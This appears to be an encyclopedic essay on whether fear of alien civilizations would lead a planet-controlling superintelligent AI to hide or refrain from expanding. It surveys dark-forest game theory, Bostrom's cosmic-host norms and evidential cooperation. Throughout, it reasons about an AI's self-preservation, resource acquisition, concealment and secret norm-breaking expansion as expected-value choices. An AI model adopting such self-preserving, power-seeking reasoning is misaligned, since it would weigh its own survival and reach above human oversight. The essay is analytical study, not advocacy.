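# Fear of extraterrestrial civilizations as a reason for an AI to stay quiet or unexpanded

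## The question and the choices open to an AI

An advanced AI in control of one planet would have to decide what to do about the rest of the galaxy. Such an AI could plan over very long times and send self-copying machines to other stars. Sending them would bring it far more matter and energy than a planet holds, but might also attract attention, and the AI would not know whether anyone stronger was out there to notice. Philosophers, astronomers and writers on AI safety have asked whether that doubt would give the AI a reason to stay quiet, by avoiding signals or activity that a distant observer could detect, or to stay unexpanded, by keeping its machines and resource use within a bounded region such as one star system.

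*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that how a superintelligent AI treats humanity could depend on whether the AI expects to meet other intelligences, on Earth or elsewhere.

### Why an AI might want more than one planet

The usual starting point is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a widely used statement of it. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and an AI that wants to make paperclips would both do better with more matter and energy, and both would achieve little if they were destroyed. Bostrom's harder case is an AI that cares only about its home planet. Even this AI could use resources from elsewhere to build stronger defences around the planet and computers to work out better uses for it. Expansion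 would take few of the AI's own resources, because it would need only one successful launch of a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself, and the copies could continue the expansion. Expanding can then be worthwhile even when each new star system adds very little.

In cosmology, *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) starts from the same tendency and treats other expanding civilizations as the limit on it, because they have already filled galaxies that a latecomer might want. Whether they would also punish a newcomer is a separate question.

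How much the thesis can predict is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that it combines two claims, that power would help with many goals and that agents will therefore seek it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given a sure escape, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad is arguing against the prediction that AI will disempower humanity, but the same reasoning applies to expansion into space. An AI could recognize that a second star system would be useful and still leave it alone. The analogy is weaker for empty space, because a bank robbery has victims and a probe landing on a lifeless asteroid has no obvious ones, so fewer of the scruples against robbery would apply.

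Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the idea in decision theory, using agents with random goals, and found some truth in it. But one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants, which limits the idea's use for prediction. It is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and an AI that already holds a planet and sees no rival looks like one. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used similar tools and found that random desires produce a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. It is hard to say whether that bias favors expansion here, because staying home avoids the risks of a launch but leaves the rest of the galaxy to chance.

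In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom predicts endless expansion for an AI with no serious rivals. He adds, in a single sentence, that if an AI is unsure whether powerful others exist, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands. Dhillon's *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI* (2025) argues that because survival is a convergent goal, an AI that thinks older intelligences may attack anything new should count exposure as perhaps its greatest danger. An AI that would otherwise send out probes to help it survive then has reason to hold them back. But fear also gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. In Bostrom's paper, even an AI that cares only about its home expands partly to defend itself.

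### Visibility, expansion and rules

Writers often treat hiding and staying home as one policy. An AI could do either without the other.

Earth is confined and visible. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, note that radio and television signals have been leaking into space in all directions for nearly a century. People have also called out on purpose: in 1974 they beamed the Arecibo message, a coded picture of human life and chemistry, at a distant star cluster, as Andrews recounts in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*

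An AI could also expand while staying quiet, though this combination is less familiar. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes an expansion that would give off almost nothing a distant telescope could detect. Each probe weighs about 10 kilograms and travels at one hundredth of the speed of light. Reaching that speed takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, a few hours' output from a square kilometre of solar collector in space. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. The probes could stay dormant most of the time and signal rarely.

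| | Confined | Expanded |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Earth today, with its radio leakage and the Arecibo message | A civilization that harvests the energy of a whole galaxy and glows with waste heat |
| **Unseen** | Dhillon's AI, which keeps its growth within what would pass for ordinary human activity | Ivliev's small, mostly dormant probes around thousands of stars |

The table's categories have no sharp boundaries. Whether something counts as unseen depends on the observer's instruments, and an older civilization may have far better ones than ours. An AI's place in the table also doesn't show its motive. Ivliev discusses an argument by Sergey Popov that a rational AI would see no point in spreading across the galaxy if the main reasons for doing so were prestige and romance. An AI that stayed home because it had no use for expansion would look the same from outside as one that stayed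 home out of fear.

Whether to follow other agents' rules is a separate choice, with no cell of its own. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic norms" to mean standards of conduct that the most powerful agents in existence may support. An AI might guess at such norms and follow them. The norms could allow a newcomer some share of resources for its own purposes, so an obedient AI might expand openly. They could also forbid expansion, and an AI that cared only about not getting caught might then expand in secret.

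### What the silent sky tells an AI

The best-known evidence about other civilizations is that nobody has seen any. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised this puzzle over lunch in 1950, and it is usually put as "where is everybody?" The solar system is 4.6 billion years old and the universe 13.8 billion, so other civilizations could have started long before us. They would not have needed fast ships either, since Ivliev estimates that a probe travelling at one hundredth of light speed would cross the disc of the Galaxy in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

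Baum and colleagues consider three kinds of answer to why we have not observed extraterrestrials. Intelligent life may be rare or short-lived. Rapid expansion may be unsustainable, so that civilizations that try it collapse and the survivors spread too slowly to have reached us. Or other civilizations may be widespread but invisible to us, either by accident or deliberately, as in the "zoo hypothesis", on which they leave Earth alone as people leave a wildlife reserve. The best choice for an AI depends on which answer is true. If it is alone, holding back does not make it safer. If fast growth ruins civilizations, it should worry more about how fast it grows than about who is watching, and if others are hiding, it should find out why.

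The silence does not show which answer is right, and two recent arguments draw opposite conclusions from it. The forum essay *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* argues that somebody else must have built a superintelligence in 13.8 billion years, that no galaxy-scale expansion is visible, and that aggressive expansion is therefore a losing strategy. On this view, an AI should take the silence as a warning. Ivliev concludes that old civilizations with the necessary technology probably never arose within reach of the solar system, since at least some of them would have sent probes. If so, an AI has no such neighbors to fear. The essay's argument depends heavily on its first step, that others existed, and the silence is itself some evidence against that step. Ivliev's argument is also open to doubt, because probes as discreet as those in the paper might be here undetected.

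### The delay that light speed imposes

An AI could try to settle the question by making itself a little more visible and waiting to see what happens. This would be very slow, because no signal travels faster than light. Baum and colleagues note that one exchange with a planet 50 light years away takes 100 years. That planet would be close by galactic standards.

Suppose the AI starts a bright industrial project in year 0, and an observer 50 light years away sees it in year 50. The AI cannot learn of any reaction until year 100, so for the first century it cannot tell whether the project is harmless or fatal. A weapon launched in year 50 at a tenth of light speed would arrive in year 550. Even if the AI switches everything off in year 1, it cannot recall the light already emitted.

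*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that an AI would have to wait for light to make the round trip before it could conclude that nobody else exists. The post suggests sending a warning to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, which would make the wait about five million years. Even then, silence would not prove that the AI was safe, because listeners might have chosen not to reply out of caution.

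### Weighing a small chance of ruin

Since the AI cannot find out in time, it has to choose under uncertainty, and most of the arguments assume that it would do so by expected value. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Say that the home system is worth 100 to the AI, that the home system plus everything it could reach is worth 150, and that expanding carries a 20 per cent chance of an attack that leaves it with nothing:

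- Stay home: 1.00 × 100 = 100
- Expand: 0.80 × 150 + 0.20 × 0 = 120

In this example, expansion is the better choice unless the chance of attack exceeds one in three. That threshold depends heavily on the value of the extra resources. If everything within reach would raise the total only to 101, a 1 per cent chance of attack is enough reason for the AI to stay home. If it would raise the total to 10,000, the AI should expand unless attack is about 99 per cent likely. The calculation also overstates the value of staying home, because it assumes that home is perfectly safe.

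The physicist Adrian Kent argues for caution in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), though he is writing about intelligent species in general, not AI. Kent argues that the chance of meeting a predator may be small, but the likely result is extinction, and new habitats and knowledge may not make up for that risk. He calls the probabilities unknowable. The case for caution also depends on the gains from expanding being modest compared with what the species already has, which would not be true for some agents.

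Ivliev does a similar calculation and gets the opposite result. Let V be the value a civilization places on its own survival and heritage, p the chance of a disaster that would wipe it out if it lived in only one place, and c the value of the resources needed to send backups to other stars. Backups are worthwhile when pV > c, which holds for almost any p because small probes would use very little of such a civilization's resources.

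The inequality leaves out the danger that the backups themselves attract an attacker. If q is the chance that they do and that the attack destroys everything, the condition becomes roughly pV > c + qV. With c close to zero, the AI is comparing p, the risk of a disaster at home, with q, which nobody has measured.

### Three positions and what divides them

The literature contains three positions on what the AI should do. According to the dark-forest argument, civilizations that cannot trust one another should hide, and should attack any others they find. According to Bostrom's cosmic-host argument, very powerful agents probably exist somewhere, and there are both prudential and moral reasons to respect whatever norms they support. The argument for expansion draws on the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" civilizations, which spread fast and stop new ones from arising where they settle.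 On this view, an AI that waits may find the space already taken.

The arguments differ first on what an observer can detect across space. If a planet with life and industry is easy to spot, hiding comes too late to be worth much. They also differ on whether anyone who found an AI would attack it, given the distances, the delays and the chance of being seen attacking. The AI's goals matter at least as much, because they determine how much it values the extra resources from expanding and so how large a risk it would take to get them. A difficulty specific to the cosmic-host argument is that an AI would need some way to work out what the norms are.

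Nobody has detected an alien civilization or built an AI as powerful as the one described here, so the subject rests on models and argument. Several writers acknowledge this. Dhillon presents the case for concealment as a thought experiment, not a forecast, and Kent suspects that most ideas about extraterrestrials are "just figments of our psyches". Some of the arguments are less speculative than others. The speed of light and the energy needed to launch a probe are ordinary physics and would constrain aliens and AIs alike. Claims about what such agents would want, or whether they would attack first, have much less support, mostly from game theory and Earth's history.

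## The case for hiding

The dark-forest argument starts from the premise that a civilization may lose everything if it announces itself to a dangerous listener, whereas hiding unnecessarily means missing only some conversation and perhaps some trade. The name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, but scientists had put forward much of the argument earlier.

### From the "Great Silence" to the novel

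*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) reviewed the existing explanations for the missing aliens. Brin noted that if slow interstellar travel is possible, spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" ought to be all over the Galaxy. Brin's *Xenology* describes one possible reason why they are not, "deadly probes". In this scenario, some civilization accidentally releases machines like the Berserkers of Fred Saberhagen's science fiction, and life becomes rare as a result. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) analysed that scenario with game theory.

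In *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, the physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera (2005) proposed the "Undetectability Conjecture", which holds that all sufficiently advanced civilizations camouflage their planets because some advanced civilizations are aggressive. Outside observers therefore receive distorted data that show no sign of life. A civilization would be visible only for the few hundred years between its first radio transmissions and its learning to hide. For example, another planet's broadcasts might have reached Earth for about 500 years and ended 200,000 years ago, when nobody here could detect them. The conjecture explains why radio searches find nothing, but it would explain this equally well whether the Galaxy held a million civilizations or none. Gato-Rivera accepts that, under the conjecture, we could not even be sure of being the only civilization in the solar system.

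Kent's version of the argument works even if no species decides to hide. If life is fairly common, species from different planets meet fairly often, and these meetings often end in extinction, then the species that survive for long will tend to be inconspicuous. Some will have hidden out of prudence. Others, Kent suggests, may have survived because they lacked the intelligence or interest to advertise themselves, or because their habitat looked worthless.

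Selection does not work this way on Earth, where many successful species live in full view of their competitors. Kent attributes the difference to distance. Habitable planets are so far apart that a predator may have no easy way to find an inhabited one unless its inhabitants reveal themselves, so staying hidden may be their best way to avoid losing a contest.

Kent also saw a problem with this, which is that a species that takes over a conspicuous planet risks becoming conspicuous itself, and a planet that suddenly goes dark is also a clue. If fear of being noticed deters every predator, the conspicuous species is safe. Kent's solution is a mixed population, in which some species attack anything they see, some watch for other attackers first, and some stay put. Selection would then make conspicuous species rarer without eliminating them. Kent admits that this is not obviously the most likely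 outcome.

Kent also argues that, if life is common, a typical species should expect that others are more developed and would win a fight. An AI that has only just taken control of its first planet would have even more reason to expect this.

Kent wrote the paper in 2005 and released it in April 2011, after coming across Gato-Rivera's work. That month Brin responded to a "Darwinian explanation" of the silence. In his reply, included in The Kurzweil Library's *A Darwinian explanation for the Fermi paradox* (2011), he wrote that the idea could be true but had been around "a boringly long time".

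### Liu's axioms

By then the argument had reached a much larger audience through Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*. A sociologist in the story uses two axioms to work out how civilizations must behave. The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization", and the second is that "civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant".

The novel adds two ideas. The first is a "chain of suspicion" between civilizations. Even if civilization A means no harm, civilization B cannot verify this and might attack out of fear. A knows this, so it has reason to fear B even if B also means no harm, and B can work this out in turn. The second is a "technological explosion", the possibility that a civilization's technology will leap ahead in much less time than an exchange of messages takes. A weak neighbor might therefore be deadly by the time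 its reply arrives. The novel concludes that a civilization should keep silent and destroy any other it finds.

To a distant observer, a planet about to build advanced AI would look close to a technological explosion. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) describes how time dilation could make a rival's progress seem just as sudden. It considers civilizations living aboard vessels that move so fast that time on board passes up to 10,000 times more slowly than outside. In one year of the passengers' time, a rival could go through 10,000 years of technical development. The vessels would also be vulnerable to destruction, and Reiss and Feng think these two dangers together give a strong motive for dark-forest behavior.

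### What the axioms leave out

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) recasts the novel's argument as a game theory problem and checks the formal claims with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The first result is that two civilizations could satisfy both of Liu's axioms, putting survival first and facing finite resources, and still live in peace. Peace is possible if they can verify each other's intentions, or if a stronger party punishes whoever breaks a treaty. It is also possible if defence is so much easier than attack that a strike would be pointless, or if they are close enough to deal with each other often and so have reputations to protect.

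To reach the novel's conclusion, Ou adds five conditions. Each one removes a reason for peace or for leaving a neighbor alone.

| Condition | What Ou assumes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Nobody can enforce agreements between civilizations | Treaties with real penalties |
| Unverifiable intentions | Friendly and hostile civilizations can send identical messages, so a message does not change the odds | Proof of goodwill |
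| Light-speed lag | An exchange of messages takes at least twice as long as light needs to cross the distance | Trust built through frequent dealings |
| Technological explosion | Capability can jump by any amount within one exchange | Safety in a neighbor's present weakness |
| First-mover advantage | For some success rates and costs, attacking first improves the attacker's chance of survival | Safety behind strong defences |

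All five are open to challenge, and some fit an AI less well than they fit the characters in a novel. The light-speed lag is one example. Suppose that in each round mutual restraint is worth 2 to each side, mutual attack is worth 1, and attacking a neighbor that holds back is worth 3. If the neighbor would answer any attack by attacking in every later round, Ou's formula makes restraint the best policy for an agent that values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. For neighbors 50 light years apart, a round takes 100 years, so the agent must discount the future by no more than about 0.7 per cent a year. For an AI that discounted it by only 0.01 per cent a year, restraint would still be the best policy with a round trip of nearly 7,000 years. Ou acknowledges that civilizations with long horizons partly escape the condition. However, the calculation assumes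 that the victim of an attack survives to retaliate, which a first strike would be intended to prevent.

The technological explosion is also a stronger assumption than it may appear. Ou shows that it requires more than unpredictable progress, because a civilization that starts far enough behind will stay behind if there is a limit on how far it can jump. Physics may well set such a limit.

Ou combines the danger from present and future enemies. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a neighbor is hostile now, and a 10 per cent chance that a harmless neighbor will become a lethal threat before the next message arrives, the total threat is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 per cent. This total includes the assumption that every neighbor that becomes able to destroy others would do so. Ou says that this is an interpretation and does not follow from the condition itself.

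The chain of suspicion turned out to be the weakest part of the case for hiding. In Ou's derivation before September 2026, suspicion grew until attack was certain. If one civilization fears a 10 per cent chance of attack, its neighbor should allow for that fear and expect 19 per cent, the first should then expect 27 per cent, and after twenty rounds the figure is about 90 per cent. Ou's revision showed that this growth depends on a hidden assumption that some peaceful civilizations would attack with almost no provocation. If all peaceful civilizations need the same amount of fear before they attack, and the initial threat is below that level, fear does not grow. Attacking on discovery is then the safer policy only if attacks usually succeed. The argument for silence does not depend on the chain of suspicion or on attacks succeeding.

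### When hiding pays

Ou's case for silence compares an agent that reveals its position with one that hides. Let d₁ be the chance that somebody detects the agent if it reveals itself, and d₀ the chance if it hides. Let e₁ be its risk of extinction once somebody has detected it, and e₀ the risk while nobody has. M is the loss from extinction, B the benefit of being visible and C the cost of hiding. The expected values are:

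- Reveal: −[d₁e₁ + (1 − d₁)e₀]M + B
- Hide: −[d₀e₁ + (1 − d₀)e₀]M − C

Subtracting one from the other shows that hiding is better exactly when

(d₁ − d₀) × (e₁ − e₀) × M > B + C

The left side is the rise in the chance of detection, times the rise in extinction risk that detection brings, times the loss from extinction. The right side is everything the agent gives up by hiding.

Suppose that the chance of detection is 2 per cent for a visible agent and 1 per cent for a hidden one, and that detection raises the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. The visible agent's total risk is 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.10 per cent. The hidden agent's is 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.05 per cent. Hiding therefore lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Even if hiding uses no resources, it is worthwhile only when visibility is worth less than 0.05 per cent of what extinction would destroy. If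 an agent values that loss at a million units, the reduction in risk is worth 500 units. The agent should hide if visibility would bring it trade worth 300 units, but not if the trade would be worth 600.

Other probabilities give very different answers. If hiding cut the chance of detection from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, and detection added 50 percentage points of risk, it would be worth giving up as much as 40 per cent of M to stay hidden.

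Silence is easier to justify than attack because the left side is positive as long as some civilizations are hostile and visibility makes detection more likely. The hostile ones are dangerous however the peaceful ones behave, and a larger number of civilizations strengthens the case. For any fixed B and C, hiding is the better choice if M is large enough, though a particular agent may not have that much to lose.

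Other writers have also found hiding easier to defend than attacking. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) compares sixteen treatments of whether to strike first. In one of them, a 2015 paper, Chao Yu recommends hiding and advises against attacking because a more advanced civilization might see the attack. In another, *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau (2026) find that staying hidden is the best choice whatever the other side does. This result follows almost directly from the rules of their game, in which a civilization that reveals its position risks destruction.

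Ou also ran simulations. In one, a hundred civilizations inherited their habits from survivors, a tenth were hostile, and attacks succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less in all twelve runs. When there were no hostile civilizations and the reward for contact was large enough, most kept broadcasting.

In a second simulation, the civilizations applied the hiding formula themselves and learned from what they saw. Those that hid had seen attacks and typically estimated a 13 per cent chance that a discovered civilization would be destroyed, while those that still broadcast had kept their starting estimate of 0.5 per cent. When Ou prevented them from learning, every civilization broadcast. Like a newcomer in this simulation, an AI looking at a silent sky has seen no attacks and has only its starting estimate to go on.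 Typically only 13 per cent of the newcomers survived their first 100 steps. Ou chose the settings, including the starting estimate, so the figures illustrate the danger of a wrong guess without measuring it.

### The formula applied to an AI

Hiding helps an AI only as far as it lowers the chance of detection, and Earth is already visible. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* points out that Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, and concludes that any society able to harm us almost certainly knows about them. Noahpinion's *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd* similarly objects that the novel depends on civilizations being naturally hidden. But an observer might ignore a planet of microbes and react to one with an AI on it. The formula should therefore use how much the AI could lower its own chance of being noticed, which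 depends on the physics of concealment.

The extinction term is also a difference, between the risk to a detected agent and the risk to an undetected one. A reply in *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* argues that hostile civilizations bent on expansion would not wait for a message before striking. If they are going to arrive anyway, a hidden AI is also in danger. If the risk to an undetected agent in the worked example rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, while the risk to a detected one stays at 6 per cent, hiding is worth only 0.01 per cent of M, a fifth of its earlier value.

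Ou uses "the benefit of visibility" to mean mainly cooperation and trade. An AI might expect little from either when a reply takes a century or more. But most of its visibility would probably come from industry, and in that case B has to include the value of everything the AI could do only by running that industry. This could be far larger than the value of conversation. Hiding might also be a heavy burden, since an AI that had to limit its energy use or disguise its waste heat would have to keep doing so for as long as the danger lasted.

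Industry also differs from messages in being useful to an AI whether or not anyone is watching. Kent observes that a message sent into an empty universe is wasted, so the sender should ask how likely the aliens are to do harm if they receive it. The chance that anyone exists affects the benefit and the danger of a message equally, so it does not change which is greater. With industry, a lower chance of aliens reduces the danger but leaves the benefit intact. An AI that thinks it is probably alone could therefore sensibly refuse to send messages and still build as much as it likes.

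### From staying quiet to staying home

Ou's proof is about revealing one's position and does not mention expansion. It supports not expanding only if spreading out makes an AI more likely to be found and this added danger outweighs whatever safety and resources the AI would gain.

Kent comes closest to making a case for staying unexpanded, suggesting that searching for new habitats might expose a species to predators and that worry about this might keep many species on their home planets. Kent also suggests that there may be limits to the territory a species can safely colonize, and that humanity might look for a way to live almost indefinitely on the solar system's resources alone.

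Ou's second simulation builds in part of the argument for staying small, because its rules make larger civilizations easier to find whether or not they hide. When Ou held every civilization at the same fixed strength, 87 per cent of newcomers survived their first 100 steps and nobody struck first. This result covers only the case in which everybody is restrained. When civilizations could grow, the non-hostile ones attacked 68 per cent of those they found that were at least five times weaker, and none that were stronger. An AI that stayed small among growing neighbors would therefore be harder to find but more tempting to attack.

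Liu's axioms do not provide the premise either. The second axiom assumes that civilizations keep expanding, and the novel's advice is about what they should do while they expand. Ou's formal model does not use that axiom.

Several writers describe civilizations that hide while they expand. Gato-Rivera's civilizations fill whole galaxies and camouflage their planets. *Hidden universal expansion* describes one that delays building Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around stars, for years or decades in each new place. Its visible structures lag behind its frontier, so observers underestimate how far it has spread. In Ivliev's scheme, each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, producing between a million and a billion small installations within a few million years. The civilization that launched them can shut each one down. An AI could accept all of Ou's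 proof and still choose a plan like this.

Expansion also changes the risk of extinction. Ou's formula uses the same two extinction risks, with and without detection, for both choices, which is reasonable when the choice is whether to send a signal. But an AI spread over a thousand star systems is harder to destroy than an AI in one. Suppose expanding raises the chance of detection from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, lowers the risk of extinction after detection from 6 per cent to 2 per cent, and lowers the risk without detection from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The AI's total risk falls from 1.05 per cent to 0.29 per cent, even though it is five times as likely to be detected. The result would be different if the first launches were conspicuous and an attack arrived before the new bases were self-sufficient.

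### How much survival has to matter

The proof also depends on how the agent values survival. Ou reads Liu's first axiom strictly, to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any outcome in which it does not. Ou's formula adds up the agent's other gains and subtracts a large number M if the agent goes extinct. Suppose those gains always lie between −100 and +100. The worst outcome with survival is then worth −100, and the best outcome without it is worth 100 − M. The agent therefore always prefers survival if M is greater than 200, twice the limit on the gains.

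However, an M just above 200 would not make the agent very cautious. With the probabilities in the first worked example, hiding would be worth 0.05 per cent of M, or about 0.1 units. The agent would therefore reveal itself for a benefit of 0.2 units, even though it would never trade certain survival for any prize. Similarly, many people who would not sell their life at any price still accept the risk of driving to the shops. The conclusion that an agent should hide whenever visibility adds any risk requires a far larger M than the survival axiom does.

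Ou acknowledges that a civilization might accept some danger for the sake of knowledge, beauty or moral principle, and that the model's conclusions would then be much less extreme. Many AIs might also accept some danger for the sake of other goals. Bostrom's paperclip-making AI, for instance, would value survival only as a means to more paperclips, and would weigh a risk of destruction against the extra paperclips it could gain.

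Ou's proof also depends on a limit to the agent's other gains. If those gains can grow without end, no finite M always puts survival first, because a large enough achievement would outweigh it. Such an agent would rank being destroyed after an enormous success above surviving with very little, so the proof would not show that it should hide.

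## The case for conforming to the rules of stronger agents

Hiding can protect an AI only from agents that could notice it but have not yet. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* is mostly about agents that are already watching the AI or are too far away ever to see it, so hiding from them would not help. The manuscript is a draft in outline form, written mainly for the people who will build a superintelligent AI, but Bostrom expects such an AI to recognize the same reasons for respecting cosmic norms.

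### Why a host might exist

Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The cosmos here includes any other universes there may be. The host could be a god, a group of galaxy-spanning civilizations or a scattering of superintelligent AIs that have never met. Bostrom thinks there probably is a cosmic host, because it could exist in several ways.

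If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, however rare they are. A finite but very large universe might well contain many. String theory and some theories of cosmic inflation also allow for a vast number of other universes. If our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it would count as a host, and so would the powerful deity that many religions describe. Bostrom is less sure about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches. Some branches would almost certainly contain a host, but those branches might carry too little weight to matter.

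A host could be likely to exist even if a dangerous neighbor is unlikely. Bostrom says that the observable universe may well contain no other civilization, and much of his case rests on beings that could never send a weapon here or that nobody could hide from.

| Possible member of the host | Could it reach the AI? | Would staying quiet help? |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization in our galaxy | Yes, after a long delay | Possibly |
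| A civilization in another universe, or too far away for its light ever to arrive | No | There is nobody to hide from |
| Whoever is running a simulation of our world | Yes, at any moment | No |
| A deity | Yes, on most accounts | No |

### Influence without contact

Even a host that could intervene might choose not to. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm, and who could legally inject a serum that guarantees it. They might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy and still hope the child chooses the farm.

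An AI outside the host's control might still have to take the host into account, partly because the AI's position could change. It might meet an older civilization in a billion years, or a simulator might start to intervene, and either could consider how the AI had behaved before.

Bostrom's other mechanism could work even if the AI and another civilization never meet or exchange signals. Suppose an AI wants there to be great music everywhere, and a civilization far beyond its reach has worked out how newly built AIs tend to behave. The civilization might choose to make music in its own territory only if it concludes that AIs of this sort follow cosmic norms. If the AI realizes this, it has a reason to follow them. This would not work on an AI that cares only about its own region, and it requires each side to predict an agent it has never observed.

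### How norms could form

Powerful agents might not agree on anything, and Bostrom allows for a host whose members fight or ignore one another as well as for a completely unified one. Its members might come to want the same things as they develop. For example, societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might drift towards shared values, or AIs that escape their makers' intentions might nearly all go wrong in the same direction. Members with different aims might also coordinate, as countries do. Even two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

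Distance limits what civilizations could coordinate on. Two civilizations in contact could negotiate, but neither could easily check what the other was doing a thousand light years inside its own territory, so their rules might cover only what is visible at the border. A civilization might also try to influence regions it does not govern, since influence may take fewer resources than conquest. Because bargaining would take millennia, it would probably have to choose a policy in advance and stick to it. Civilizations that can neither meet nor signal could only reason about one another and adopt policies they expect similar agents to adopt too.

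Contact and influence can also produce rules that one agent can impose on all the others with almost no effort. This is domination rather than a norm, which lasts because many agents expect one another to keep it. An AI facing domination has a strong reason to comply wherever the dominant agent can reach it, but little reason to comply elsewhere. A norm can give the AI a reason to comply even when unobserved, because other agents are relying on it.

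### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the best-developed account of how agents might cooperate without contact. The LessWrong entry *evidential cooperation in large worlds* traces it to a 2017 paper by Caspar Oesterheld. Its central idea is that my decision bears on what agents similar to me decide, even if they never observe what I do (Chi and Aldred, 2024, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*).

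The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are exact copies who reason identically, they will make the same choice, so each can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other is cooperating. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory recommend cooperating here. Standard causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, so it recommends defecting, and an AI that followed it would have no reason to practice ECL.

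A large enough universe should contain many agents that reason much as a given AI does but want different things. Treutlein identifies these differences as a source of gains from trade. Suppose an AI can use a star system purely for its own goal, which is worth 10 to it, or in a way that is worth 7 to itself and 7 to an agent beyond its reach. The distant agent has the same choice. Each gets 10 if both are selfish and 14 if both compromise. If the AI's choice is no evidence of what the other agent will do, the AI always gains 3 by being selfish. But if choosing to compromise raises the probability that the other agent does the same by r, compromise is better when 7r > 3, which means r must be above about 43 percentage points.

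Few strangers would be that closely correlated, so the size of the world matters. Suppose the AI loses 3 units of value by compromising, while each of 1,000 distant agents gains 0.1, and each of them can give the AI 0.1 by compromising too. The AI then gains in expectation if its compromising raises the probability that each of them will compromise by more than 3 percentage points.

A comment under *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* contrasts ECL with acausal trade, a bargain between agents who can only model each other. In acausal trade, an agent usually wants to verify that its partner is cooperating. ECL does not need this check, because the agent's own choice is the evidence of its partner's cooperation.

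An AI persuaded by ECL would have no particular reason to be afraid, since nobody is threatening it, and little reason to stay home. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden takes the principle to be that one should benefit the values of agents whose decisions may correlate with one's own. Leaving a star system alone does nothing for an agent that can never reach it, unless that agent values untouched stars. In the example above, the AI helps its partner by using the star system. It would more naturally expand and use some of the resources it gains to promote what others value.

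### Prudence, morality and the good cosmic citizen

Bostrom's prudential reason for respecting cosmic norms is that an agent's behavior may affect what happens to it, or to things it cares about. He also gives moral reasons. Cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, might be part of what morality consists of. If morality is independent of what anybody wants, the host's members may still understand it better than we do, since they would be far ahead of us in almost every other field.

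Everyday examples also support deference. A traveller in a sleeping compartment may have a duty to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if the traveller is strong enough to close it. A guest should follow the rules of the house, and a new immigrant should obey the law, including laws that seem mildly harmful. These comparisons fit an AI imperfectly, because guests and immigrants have usually chosen to come, while an AI that comes into existence in the host's domain has not.

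Bostrom observes that some prudential reasons for conforming depend on uncertainty. An AI that does not know who is out there has reason to behave as though somebody might hold it to account. If it found out that nobody could, it might go on complying only if it had moral motives.

Bostrom's model for a newcomer is a good cosmic citizen, an AI that respects the host's norms, cooperates broadly and does not assert itself too much. If members of the host are in conflict, it might help end the fighting, as a neutral country can by giving humanitarian aid or proposing a settlement. Besides its share of resources, it may have a say in what the norms should be, but it does not decide how large a say.

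As a limiting case, Bostrom imagines an AI fully aligned with the host, which would shut itself down if it came to believe that the host would prefer it not to exist. He argues that the host therefore has little to lose from such an AI. He doesn't present shutting down as the duty of every good citizen. An AI that complied only to protect itself would have no reason to shut itself down.

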